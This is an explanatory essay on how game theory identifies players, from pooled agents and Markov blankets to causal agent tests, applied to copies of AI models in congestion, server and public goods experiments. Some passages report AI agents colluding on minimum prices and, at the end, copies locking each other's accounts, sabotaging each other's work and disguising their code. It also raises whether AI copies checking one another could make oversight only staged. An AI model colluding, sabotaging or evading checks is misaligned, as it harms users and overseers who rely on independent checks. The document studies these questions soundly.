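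Logarithmic pooling has the same limitation when there are only two outcomes. Suppose two friends choosing between pizza and curry pick pizza with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The pooled probability of pizza is 0.857, so the first friend loses 0.094 and the second gains 0.079. The pooled probability always lies between the friends' own, so the one with the stronger preference loses if they prefer the same dish, and both lose if they prefer different dishes.

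With three or more outcomes, every member can gain, as in the table, but for some sets of agents no choice of weights achieves this. Members that differ only slightly from the group as a whole can't all gain either.

These gains depend on the model's agents drawing their choices from probability distributions instead of maximising their payoffs. A group can therefore help its members by making their choices less random. Each friend would get its best payoff, −0.105, by always ordering pizza. A player in ordinary game theory would do that and gain nothing from being in the group.

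### Why a part can lose when its member gains

An agent in this model can itself be a pool of smaller agents. Suppose the first friend consists of two equally weighted parts. One chooses pizza with probability 0.497, curry with 0.497 and sushi with 0.006. The other chooses pizza with probability 0.979, curry with 0.010 and sushi with 0.011. Pooling the two gives the first friend's distribution.

| Average payoff | Choosing alone | First friend chooses | Both friends choose together |
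|---|---|---|---|
| Part that likes curry | −0.724 | −0.744 | −0.839 |
| Part that wants pizza | −0.115 | −0.480 | −0.305 |
| First friend | −0.358 | −0.358 | −0.318 |

When the friends combine, they order less curry. The first friend's curry-liking part loses about 0.096, and the part that wants pizza gains about 0.175. The friend's gain of 0.040 is the average of the two, so a member can gain even when one of its parts loses. Both parts do worse than they would by choosing alone, by about 0.116 and 0.190 respectively.

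Lee and colleagues prove that replacing a member with parts that pool to it, and dividing its weight among them in the same proportions, never changes what the group does. A restaurant taking the order therefore doesn't need to know about the parts. But whether the group counts as composed depends on how finely the modeller divides it. The friends pass the test as two members and fail it as three, although they order the same food. A modeller who nests agents inside agents therefore has to check for gains at each level separately.

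This covers part of Kulveit's third requirement, since the model can represent a whole doing well while a part does badly. It doesn't yet represent a company that tries to make its employees more loyal, because the pool makes no moves against its members. The members don't choose strategically either, so Moen's objection about voting has no counterpart in the model.

Lee and colleagues apply the model to the personas inside a language model, such as a helpful one and a hostile one. Suppose training gives the helpful persona more weight but barely changes the language model's overall behaviour. If the other personas that pull in the helpful direction keep their weight, a persona that pulls the other way must gain some to offset the change. The result is about distributions, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found such personas inside any particular language model.

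They also prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be divided into any number of different parts, in many ways. The first friend could consist of five parts as easily as two. Someone who knows only how often the friend orders each dish can't tell whether any of these divisions is real, or which one. Finding out would require evidence about the parts themselves, such as how closely they are connected and what each does when the others change.

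## Finding the boundary in the data

A modeller may be able to calculate where one agent ends and another begins from how a system behaves, rather than deciding it in advance. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and a heated room is a simple case for comparing them. A thermostat reads the temperature and switches a heater on when the room is colder than the dial setting. The owner sets the dial and pays the bill. Most people would say that the owner is an agent and the room is not, but would be unsure about the thermostat.

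### Markov blankets

Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose a room is cold half the time, the thermostat's sensor is right nine times out of ten, and the circuit behind it registers the sensor's reading correctly nine times out of ten. The circuit registers "cold" 82 per cent of the time when the room is cold (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 18 per cent of the time when it is warm, so the circuit carries information about the room. But once we know that the sensor reads "cold", the chance that the circuit registers "cold" is 90 per cent whether the room is cold or warm.

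A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates everything inside a system from everything outside it in this way. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* writes η for the external states, μ for the internal ones and b for the blanket, and requires that

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b).

Its examples are a brain, whose blanket is its sensory receptors and muscles, and a bacillus, whose blanket is its cell membrane and actin filaments. The thermostat's blanket would be its sensor, which carries influences in, and its switch, which carries them out.

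The idea comes from statistics, but the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues made it central to the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things and other self-organising systems persist. Some supporters of the principle treat the blanket as a thing's real edge. *Multiscale integration* describes the blanket as what "sets something apart from that which it is not", and treats a cell's membrane as its blanket.

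Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this confuses a model with the thing it models. In statistics, a blanket is a feature of a scientist's model. They call this a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". Pearl blankets are uncontroversial but don't settle where an organism or a mind ends. Friston blankets need extra assumptions about reality to settle it, and those assumptions largely determine the answer.

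At any one reading, the weather affects the thermostat's circuit only through the room's temperature. The room's temperature is therefore also a blanket, with the thermostat on one side and the weather on the other. The equation doesn't determine which blanket is the thermostat's edge. A modeller who records the room and the circuit but not the sensor will find no blanket between the two, although the device is the same.

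Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between Markov blankets as tools and Markov blankets as real things. That seems right for a cell, where the statistical boundary roughly follows a membrane that physically separates the cell from its surroundings. But in that case the evidence that the boundary is real comes from the membrane, and the equation alone would not have provided that evidence.

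### How much of its own future a system carries

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that individuals are aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. They wanted a method for identifying individuals that didn't rely on membranes and would work even for a visitor to another planet who didn't know what life there looked like.

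They measure information in bits. The entropy H of a quantity is the uncertainty about it, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin with two heads. The mutual information between S and R is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(S; R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S, R),

where H(S, R) is the entropy of the pair. For two fair coins that always land the same way, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two unconnected coins, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

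Krakauer and colleagues then divide the world into a system and its environment and define three quantities:

- **Organismal individuality** is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state.
- **Colonial individuality** is the information that the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the state of the environment.
- **Environmental determination** is the information that the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's present state.

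Suppose the system is the heater and the environment is the room. Every minute, the thermostat checks the room and sets the heater for the next minute. The room is cold half the time, and nine times out of ten it is in the same state as a minute earlier. If the heater is on, the room was cold at the last check and probably still is, so the heater will probably stay on. This gives an organismal score of 0.53 bits. But someone who can see the room already knows what the heater will do next, so the colonial score is zero.

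The table compares this heater with two others. The first has a single button that toggles it on or off, and its owner tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to press it. The second is as likely to be on as off, and nobody ever touches it.

| Heater | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the thermostat | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Button pressed at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
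| Never touched | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The heater with the button scores on the colonial measure because its next state depends on its present state and the button together. Krakauer and colleagues expect this pattern in microbes, which regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings. They expect complex organisms to score well on the organismal measure, which also counts information the system shares with its environment. The untouched heater has the highest possible score on both measures, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that a system completely insensitive to its environment is not adaptive in any real sense.

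They set no minimum for how much information about its future a system must carry. They treat individuality as a matter of degree, and count a near-maximal transfer of information as evidence for it. Individuals can also contain other individuals, so a modeller may have many candidates to compare. According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. That makes 6 ways for three variables, such as the heater, the room and the owner, and 1,022 for ten.

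Choosing the division with the highest score doesn't work because neither individuality measure ever falls when the system grows. Treating the heater and the room as one system raises the organismal score from 0.53 to 1 bit. Adding a neighbour's untouched heater raises it by another bit, although the two houses don't interact. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty for size, which someone has to choose. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule for its model ecosystem. A set of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse.

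*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that no measure of content can tell two exact copies apart, because their content is the same. It proposes intervening instead. With two identical thermostats, for example, an observer could turn the dial on one and see which heater responds.

### Whether it would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also uses a test based on interventions. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

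Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.3. The procedure has four steps.

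1. The experimenter lists the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a rule behind it: how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be.
2. She changes one rule at a time, holds the others fixed and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts going left. It also does so if the ice makes it slip three times out of four.
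3. She breaks links to find out why the mouse responds. If it is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to where the cheese is too. The choice is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is its payoff.
4. She groups each decision with the payoffs that drive it. Each connected group is one agent.

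The result is a list of decision points and payoffs, grouped by player. Kenton and colleagues prove that the list is correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change and that the experimenter can alter every rule.

Suppose someone rewires the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it fails the test for being an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. An owner who feels the cold and switches the heater off passes the test on their own.

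They apply the same reasoning to AI. A trained system that no longer learns generally fails the test, while the training process passes because it would have produced a different system if the system's actions had had different effects. But an AI agent can pass without retraining if it changes its plan after reading in its instructions that a command now has a different effect.

The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

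| Variables in the model | Decision | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of these models is wrong. Somebody chose which thermometer to make, and in a model that leaves out the blueprint, that choice is attributed to the thermometer.

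The number of agents can also depend on which variables the model includes. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts the reward for each possible action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The test finds two agents, since the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor acts on them. A model with fewer variables shows one agent pursuing reward, and Kenton and colleagues consider that accurate too. They reject a diagram in which the critic is the only agent, because it suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, when in practice it is.

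The test has trouble with players who share a payoff. In one example, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching the human. Both get the same payoff, so the test assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it, perhaps by checking what each decision-maker remembers. The test would also merge bridge partners, though many game theorists would accept the result in that case. It can also miss a player whose choices affect its own payoff only through another player's reaction, which is a serious gap.

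### Whether a group is more than its parts

The tests so far are little help in deciding when ten AI agents working side by side amount to one larger unit. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for an answer in synergy, which is information that several sources give only together. For example, if a staircase lamp has a switch on each floor, neither switch's position alone shows whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together do. Two thermometers in the same room, by contrast, give mostly redundant information, since either one would do.

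In Riedl's task, each of ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all reason alike usually fail. Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 173, and each keeps guessing the middle of the remaining range. They all say 25, then 12, 18, 15, 16 and 17, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 160 and 170. They then get stuck, because no whole number multiplied by ten gives 173. They can only succeed by making different guesses, such as seven saying 17 and three saying 18.

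Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025). In the plain condition, the agents got the game's rules and a tip to guess the middle of the range. In the persona condition, each agent also got a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

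One of Riedl's measures is the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting their next ones. Another is how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, the distance between its total and the target.

| Condition | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Do three agents together predict the group's next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No (p = 0.97) |
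| Persona | 44% | No (p = 0.85) |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Agents in the third condition also differed from one another most consistently. For example, some regularly guessed higher than others. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group with a shared direction.

The evidence for this is mixed. The third condition had the least synergy between pairs. But when Riedl sorted the guesses into three bands instead of two, and subtracted what agents would do if they only followed the feedback, it was the only condition that still showed synergy. Riedl also tested whether the group's error predicts its future error better than the separate guesses do. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed individually, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling all the groups.

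The more integrated groups didn't succeed significantly more often either. Across the conditions, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the two together did, and each increased the benefit of the other by 27 per cent on a log-odds scale. This makes sense because the agents need to aim at the same total while making different guesses. Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

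In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) proposed a general standard under which researchers would call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Better performance alone would not be enough. They add that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can supply only redundant information, so a group's members must differ in some way for it to have any synergy. Redundancy is also useful, because a group whose members all carry the same information can lose one without losing much.

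This standard is stricter than saying that a team is "more than the sum of its parts", but it still leaves choices to the researcher. With two sources, one can measure what each reveals and what they reveal together. That gives three measurements for four unknowns: the redundant information, the synergy and what is unique to each source. Researchers therefore have to add a definition, usually of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas report that some of the requirements behind the rival definitions are incompatible, and that none is best for every purpose.

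### Integration without a payoff

Even a clear finding of synergy would not give the group a payoff. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, not on what the outcomes are. If we swapped "on" and "off" throughout the thermostat example, the device would heat warm rooms and leave cold ones alone, but its scores in the table of heaters would be the same. A payoff has to rank outcomes, and a measure that gives opposite devices the same score can't do that.

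Integration can also be high between opponents. In chess, the position two moves from now depends on both players' moves together, but nobody would treat them as a single player. Conversely, two boats that are out of contact may show no synergy even though they are carrying out one owner's plan. Riedl describes synergy as a structural property that also occurs in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thinking. List's conditions for group agency require more, including having goals.

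Riedl prompted each agent to help the group reach the target number. To find out whether the group itself pursues that goal, one could use synergy to pick out a candidate and then the causal test to see what it responds to. For example, an experimenter could announce that the group now scores by missing the number, and see whether its total moves away from the target.

### Facts or modelling choices

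Krakauer and colleagues ask whether an ant colony is an individual only because humans see it as one, or in some deeper physical sense, and they hope measurement can settle the question. Dennett's intentional stance gives the observer a larger role. A thermostat's owner can predict it well by saying it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, while an electrician who has to find out why the switch sticks will do better with a wiring diagram.

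Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that any measurement of agency must be relative to a reference frame. They start from Dennett's puzzle of how to decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent, and argue that each property earlier authors had proposed as essential to agency also depends on a frame. The thermometer example supports this, at least for the causal test, because the same object is a decision in one model and a payoff in another.

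Boundaries are relative to a frame, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. Speed is relative to a frame too. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and she can be wrong about either speed. Similarly, once a modeller has chosen the variables, the timescale and the changes to test, it is a fact that the thermostat doesn't adapt when the heater starts to cool the room.

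Some boundaries also persist through more changes of frame than others, which is probably the best evidence that they are more than a convenience. *Individuality from information and intervention* uses this idea in its measure, which varies one parameter, tracks how individuals appear, split and merge, and grades each split by the range of parameter values over which it persists.

The question a modeller wants to answer narrows the choice of frame for a game. In a model of one evening's heating, the thermostat is a fixed rule and the owner is the only player. If a lodger keeps turning the dial back up, the lodger is a second player. In a model of the next ten years, the manufacturer may also be a player, because it can redesign the thermostat when customers complain.

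## Copies of one AI model: one player or many

An AI model is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a company can run thousands of instances of it at once. Each instance has its own conversation and memory, but they all use the same weights. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares this to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that it can be cut down while the others stay standing, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth.

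Kulveit warns that the results of game theory depend heavily on how one identifies the players. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. Because the same brain controls both hands, it is easy to stage a fight but hard to have a real one. Many plans for AI safety rely on setting AI systems against each other, for example by having one check another's work. If the two systems are effectively one player, the check may also be staged rather than real.

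### What "an AI" can refer to

Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, notes that people use "an AI" to mean a model's weights, one instance with the software around it, or a persona that several models share, such as Claude. Kulveit's candidates for what counts as one AI also include a single conversation and all of today's similar AI systems taken together. These candidates differ in which choices they could make.

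| Candidate | What it could choose |
|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing by themselves; they determine how likely each response to each input is |
| An instance in one conversation | Its next reply, given what that conversation contains |
| An instance with tools and memory | What to buy, write or send, over hours or days |
| A persona | Nothing apart from the instances that adopt it, though it may shape what they aim for |
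| A coordinated group of instances | How to divide a task or whether to accept an offer, if it has a way to settle such questions |
| All similar AI systems together | Nothing, unless they find a way to decide together |

In game-theoretic terms, a model's weights are closer to a strategy than to a player, because they determine in advance how the model responds to every input. Either the developer chose that strategy by training the model, or the customer chose it by picking this model over another.

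Counting players by weights can also give a different answer from counting them by persona. Kulveit points out that one set of weights can support both a polite character and a sneaky one, and that further training could probably recreate a character on another model's weights.

Variengien thinks that weights, instances and personas are all poor guides to who is acting when many instances work together. They don't show who the other party is when someone makes a deal with an AI, or who the parties are in a conflict between AIs. He proposes treating groups of instances that take coordinated action as "AI organisations", and applying what people already know about organisations, from freelancers to nation states.

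Suppose a laboratory promises an instance of a model a reward for reporting its own mistakes, and the conversation ends an hour later. A company stays bound by a contract after the employee who signed it leaves, because it keeps records and later staff have reasons to honour them. To find out whether the laboratory has also made a deal with something that lasts, we can check whether later instances can read a record of the deal and have a reason to act on it.

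The comparison helps only when the instances are organised in some way. A thousand instances answering unconnected customers are more like the crowd that List described to Franklin and Rachman. Variengien adds that the kind of organisation to expect depends on which notion of self AIs adopt. An instance that uses "I" to mean all copies of the model might give up its own task to help another copy, but it would need some other reason to do so if "I" meant only the current conversation.

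### Three ways to act alike

Two instances follow the same rule if they respond to the same input with the same probabilities. Suppose the rule is to take the left or right road with equal probability. If each instance makes an independent random draw, they take different roads half the time.

The choices of two copies are correlated if knowing one choice helps to predict the other. For example, if both copies see the same number and follow the rule "go left when it is even and right when it is odd", they always take the same road, even when both would be better off on different roads.

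Two instances choose jointly for a common payoff if they compare combinations of actions and carry out the one that is best for the pair, which may well mean taking different roads. They don't need to follow the same rule to do this, just as bridge partners can bid quite differently and still play for one score. Acting alike is also not enough, since strangers who all bring umbrellas because of the same forecast aren't working toward anything together.

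Copies of a model often behave alike without any joint decision. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model came online together to write a game. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name. Duplicate names are a nuisance on a shared project, and a team that had planned its work would have avoided them.

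### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Some people think that sameness alone can give copies a reason to cooperate. Suppose two instances with the same weights and input play Osborne's prisoner's dilemma, and neither has any randomness. Each gets 2 if both stay quiet and 1 if both fink. If only one finks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The argument for staying quiet goes as follows.

1. The two instances respond to the same input in the same way, so they will make the same choice.
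2. The only possible outcomes are therefore that both stay quiet or that both fink.
3. Each instance gets 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.
4. An instance should choose the action that goes with the better of the possible outcomes.
5. Each instance should therefore stay quiet.

A causal decision theorist, who judges an action by what it brings about, can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. The other instance runs on another machine, and this instance's choice has no effect on it. As in the ordinary dilemma, finking is better by 1 whatever the other does. Two causal decision theorists end up with 1 each, but neither could have done better by changing only its own choice.

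Evidential decision theorists judge an action by the outcome they should expect on learning that they have taken it. An instance that learns it is staying quiet also learns that its copy is staying quiet, so it should expect a payoff of 2. Defenders of the argument add that copies who accept it do better than copies who don't. Causal decision theorists reply that these copies do better because each was lucky enough to face a cooperative opponent, and that either would have got 3 by finking.

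The evidential argument can hold for imperfect copies too. If an instance's choice matches the other's with probability r, whichever option it picks, its average payoff is 2r for staying quiet and r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r, for finking. Staying quiet is better if r is above 3/4. The probability could easily be lower than that for instances with different memories or some randomness in their replies.

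Part of the disagreement disappears if a developer chooses how the model will respond. A developer who wants both instances to do well affects both choices at once, so even a causal decision theorist would advise making the model stay quiet. The head office that writes one rule for every branch is in the same position. The disagreement also disappears if each instance cares about the total payoff instead of its own. Staying quiet then gives a total of 4 instead of 3 if the other stays quiet, and 3 instead of 2 if the other finks, so it is better either way. But sharing weights doesn't guarantee that instances care about the total, especially when they work for different people.

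Kulveit describes a related way in which similar AI systems might coordinate. If one system predicts that another with the same architecture and training will take some action, it can treat this as evidence that it will take that action too, and the prediction becomes a reason to act. This last step from prediction to reason is doubtful, since expecting to do something isn't normally a reason to do it. The same reasoning would also work just as well for bad actions, because copies that expect each other to defect would then defect and confirm the prediction.

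Anthropic saw something close to this when its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. The first two steps of the argument more or less held, but the agents ended up at the worse of the two matching outcomes.

### Fifty agents on two roads

Making the same choice can benefit both players in the prisoner's dilemma, but it causes congestion when drivers choose between roads. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose between two identical roads each day for 60 days. Each agent was a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. If n of the 50 take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent knew the rules and its own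 last five trips. The rest of its information depended on a daily message.

| Daily message | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads every morning, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96 per cent stayed on one road. Each agent apparently avoided the emptier road because it expected the others to go there. Nobody did, so the agents received the same tip and warning the next day. Ezaki and colleagues extended these runs to 100 days, and no group escaped this pattern.

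With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. If only one agent switched to the other road, its trip would take 26.4 minutes, almost 69 minutes less.

This outcome fits neither one player controlling all 50 agents nor 50 separate players. A single player who wanted the shortest average trip would send 25 agents down each road. Fifty separate players in a Nash equilibrium would also split evenly, since anyone who then switched would make their own trip longer. Even a forgetful player who couldn't tell its 50 parts apart could have each toss a coin to choose a road, for an average of 60.8 minutes. Predicting the 95 minutes requires knowing how this AI model responds to this message.

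Other models responded differently. Adding the warning lengthened trips by about 3 minutes for groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but neither got stuck on one road. GPT-5.4 mini didn't get stuck either when it could reason before answering, though the warning still made its trips longer. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, got stuck even when it received only the tip. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the model's weights, and more reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem.

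Giving copies different information shortened the average trip. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when every agent saw yesterday's travel times, 95 when every agent got the warning, and 65 when 5 got the warning and the other 15 saw the travel times.

### When people share the roads

People did much better in the same game. Ezaki and colleagues split 240 participants into twelve groups of 20, and gave half the groups the travel times and the other half the tip with the warning. The average trip took about 62 minutes with either message. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, and these habits roughly cancelled each other out.

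Another 240 people then shared the roads in groups of 20 that included 5, 10 or 15 agents, all with the warning. The people knew that some of the other players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents in the group of 20 | Average trip, everyone | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | How often people took the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 65% |
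| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 91% |

If 15 agents all take one road and 5 people take the other, the agents' trip lasts 80 minutes and the people's 40, which is very close to the last row. People were able to take advantage of the agents because they tended to stay on a road after a fast trip and leave it after a slow one. They didn't need to understand the agents to do this. Their guesses at the share of agents averaged between 63 and 69 per cent whether the true figure was 25, 50 or 75.

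The agents were hardly opponents for these people, since a modeller could replace all 15 with a fixed block of traffic on one road and predict the people's trips about as well. The agents still weren't a composite player, because a player who controlled all 15 would have moved some of them off that road. If each agent had been driving for a client, the clients would have been worse off than if one player had controlled all the agents.

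### Nine agents and two servers

Agents that all get the same message might do better if something distinguished them from each other. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with nine agents that each had one job to finish before a deadline. In the last round, server A could process six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed server A as out of service, but every agent also saw a record showing that server A was working again.

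The nine agents could finish eight jobs, for example if seven chose A and two chose B. If all nine chose A, they finished only six and left B unused. An agent that expected the others to choose A should have chosen B, where its job was certain to finish, instead of taking a 6 in 9 chance at A. But no agent could see the others' choices, and all nine had the same prompt. If each agent chooses A independently with the same probability, the best possible average is 7.40 finished jobs, which occurs when that probability is about 0.74.

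The researchers then added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Overall, the two conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents shared a group.

| Jobs finished, on average | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
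| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol's agents chose A almost equally often with common and different numbers, 160 and 158 times out of 216, but the choices were distributed differently within each group. In a related test where each agent had its own number, Sol's agents never chose B when the number was below 0.7, and chose it two times out of three when it was higher. This rule spreads a group over both servers when its agents have different numbers, but tends to move the whole group together when they have a common number. The groups with a common number that mostly moved to B finished only two to four jobs.

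Two other models gained little or nothing, because different inputs help only if the model responds to the difference. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time in all three conditions, and GPT-6 Luna chose B only four times in 216 decisions when the numbers differed.

A shared coin helped the two partners in the guessing game because they had to give the same answer, but a shared number was useless or harmful for the nine agents, who had to give different answers. A vendor that sends every fishing boat the same random number each morning might help the boats meet in one place, but could also send them all to a fishing ground with room for only two.

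The successful groups also did not choose jointly for a common payoff. Each agent was told to finish its own job, and nobody gave the group a goal. The nine agents were following one rule with nine different inputs, though a modeller who saw only the 7.25 might take them for a well-run team. A planner for the whole group could have finished all eight jobs every time. With different numbers, 9 of Sol's 24 groups and 13 of Gemini's finished all eight.

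### Telling a model that it faces itself

On the roads and servers, the agents had no information about whether the others were copies. Knowing it might change what they do, as the argument about the prisoner's dilemma suggests it should. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, looked at this with a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, every player gets 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. A player who contributes C when the total is T therefore earns, with two players,

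(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a player who cares only about its own points in that round contributes nothing. If both players contribute nothing, each earns 10, but each would earn 16 if both contributed everything.

In the first two studies, GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. The experimenters told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that its opponent had the same name as it did. They also told it to put the common good first, told it to put its own points first, or gave it neither instruction. The table shows how the average contribution changed when they told a model that its opponent shared its name. Only some of the differences are statistically significant.

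| | First study, both told to serve the common good | First study, both told to be selfish | Second study, both told to serve the common good | Second study, both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, the name raised contributions among selfish players and lowered them among public-spirited ones. If the models had been following the copy argument, it should have raised contributions in both groups. Long and Teplica suspect that the public-spirited models became wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. The second study reworded the prompts, didn't ask for reasons, and didn't repeat the opponent's name every round. Most of the effect disappeared, so it depended at least partly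 on how the experimenters prompted the models.

Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. When told that they were playing against themselves, public-spirited instances of Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round, as did selfish instances of Qwen3. Selfish instances of Llama 4 stopped contributing sooner when told this, and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

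All four models are now well behind the best ones, so we can infer little about current AI agents from the sizes of these effects. But the experiment separates being a copy from believing that one faces a copy. The models in the first two studies believed they faced a copy when they did not, while the agents on the two roads were copies of each other but did not believe they were facing copies.

### Instances as colleagues

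Anthropic ran experiments with newer models and gave the instances more to do than pick a number. It found that agents work together well when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a request and getting back a result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as lasting peers with their own goals.

Copies with the same prompt can become different as they work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21. But the agents with the forum used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

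Instances with the same weights can also have different information. In another test, each of four agents knew some facts that they all shared and some that only it knew, and the shared facts pointed to the wrong choice. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A modeller who treated the four agents as one player with all their knowledge would have been wrong about most of these groups.

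Some groups of copies did find a common interest. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each had to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. The agents were a coalition rather than one player, because any of them could still have undercut the rest. The test didn't include a mixed group for comparison, so it doesn't show that being copies made this easier.

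Copies of a model that have the same weights but different goals can behave as separate players. In the clearest case, Anthropic gave three copies conflicting orders. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

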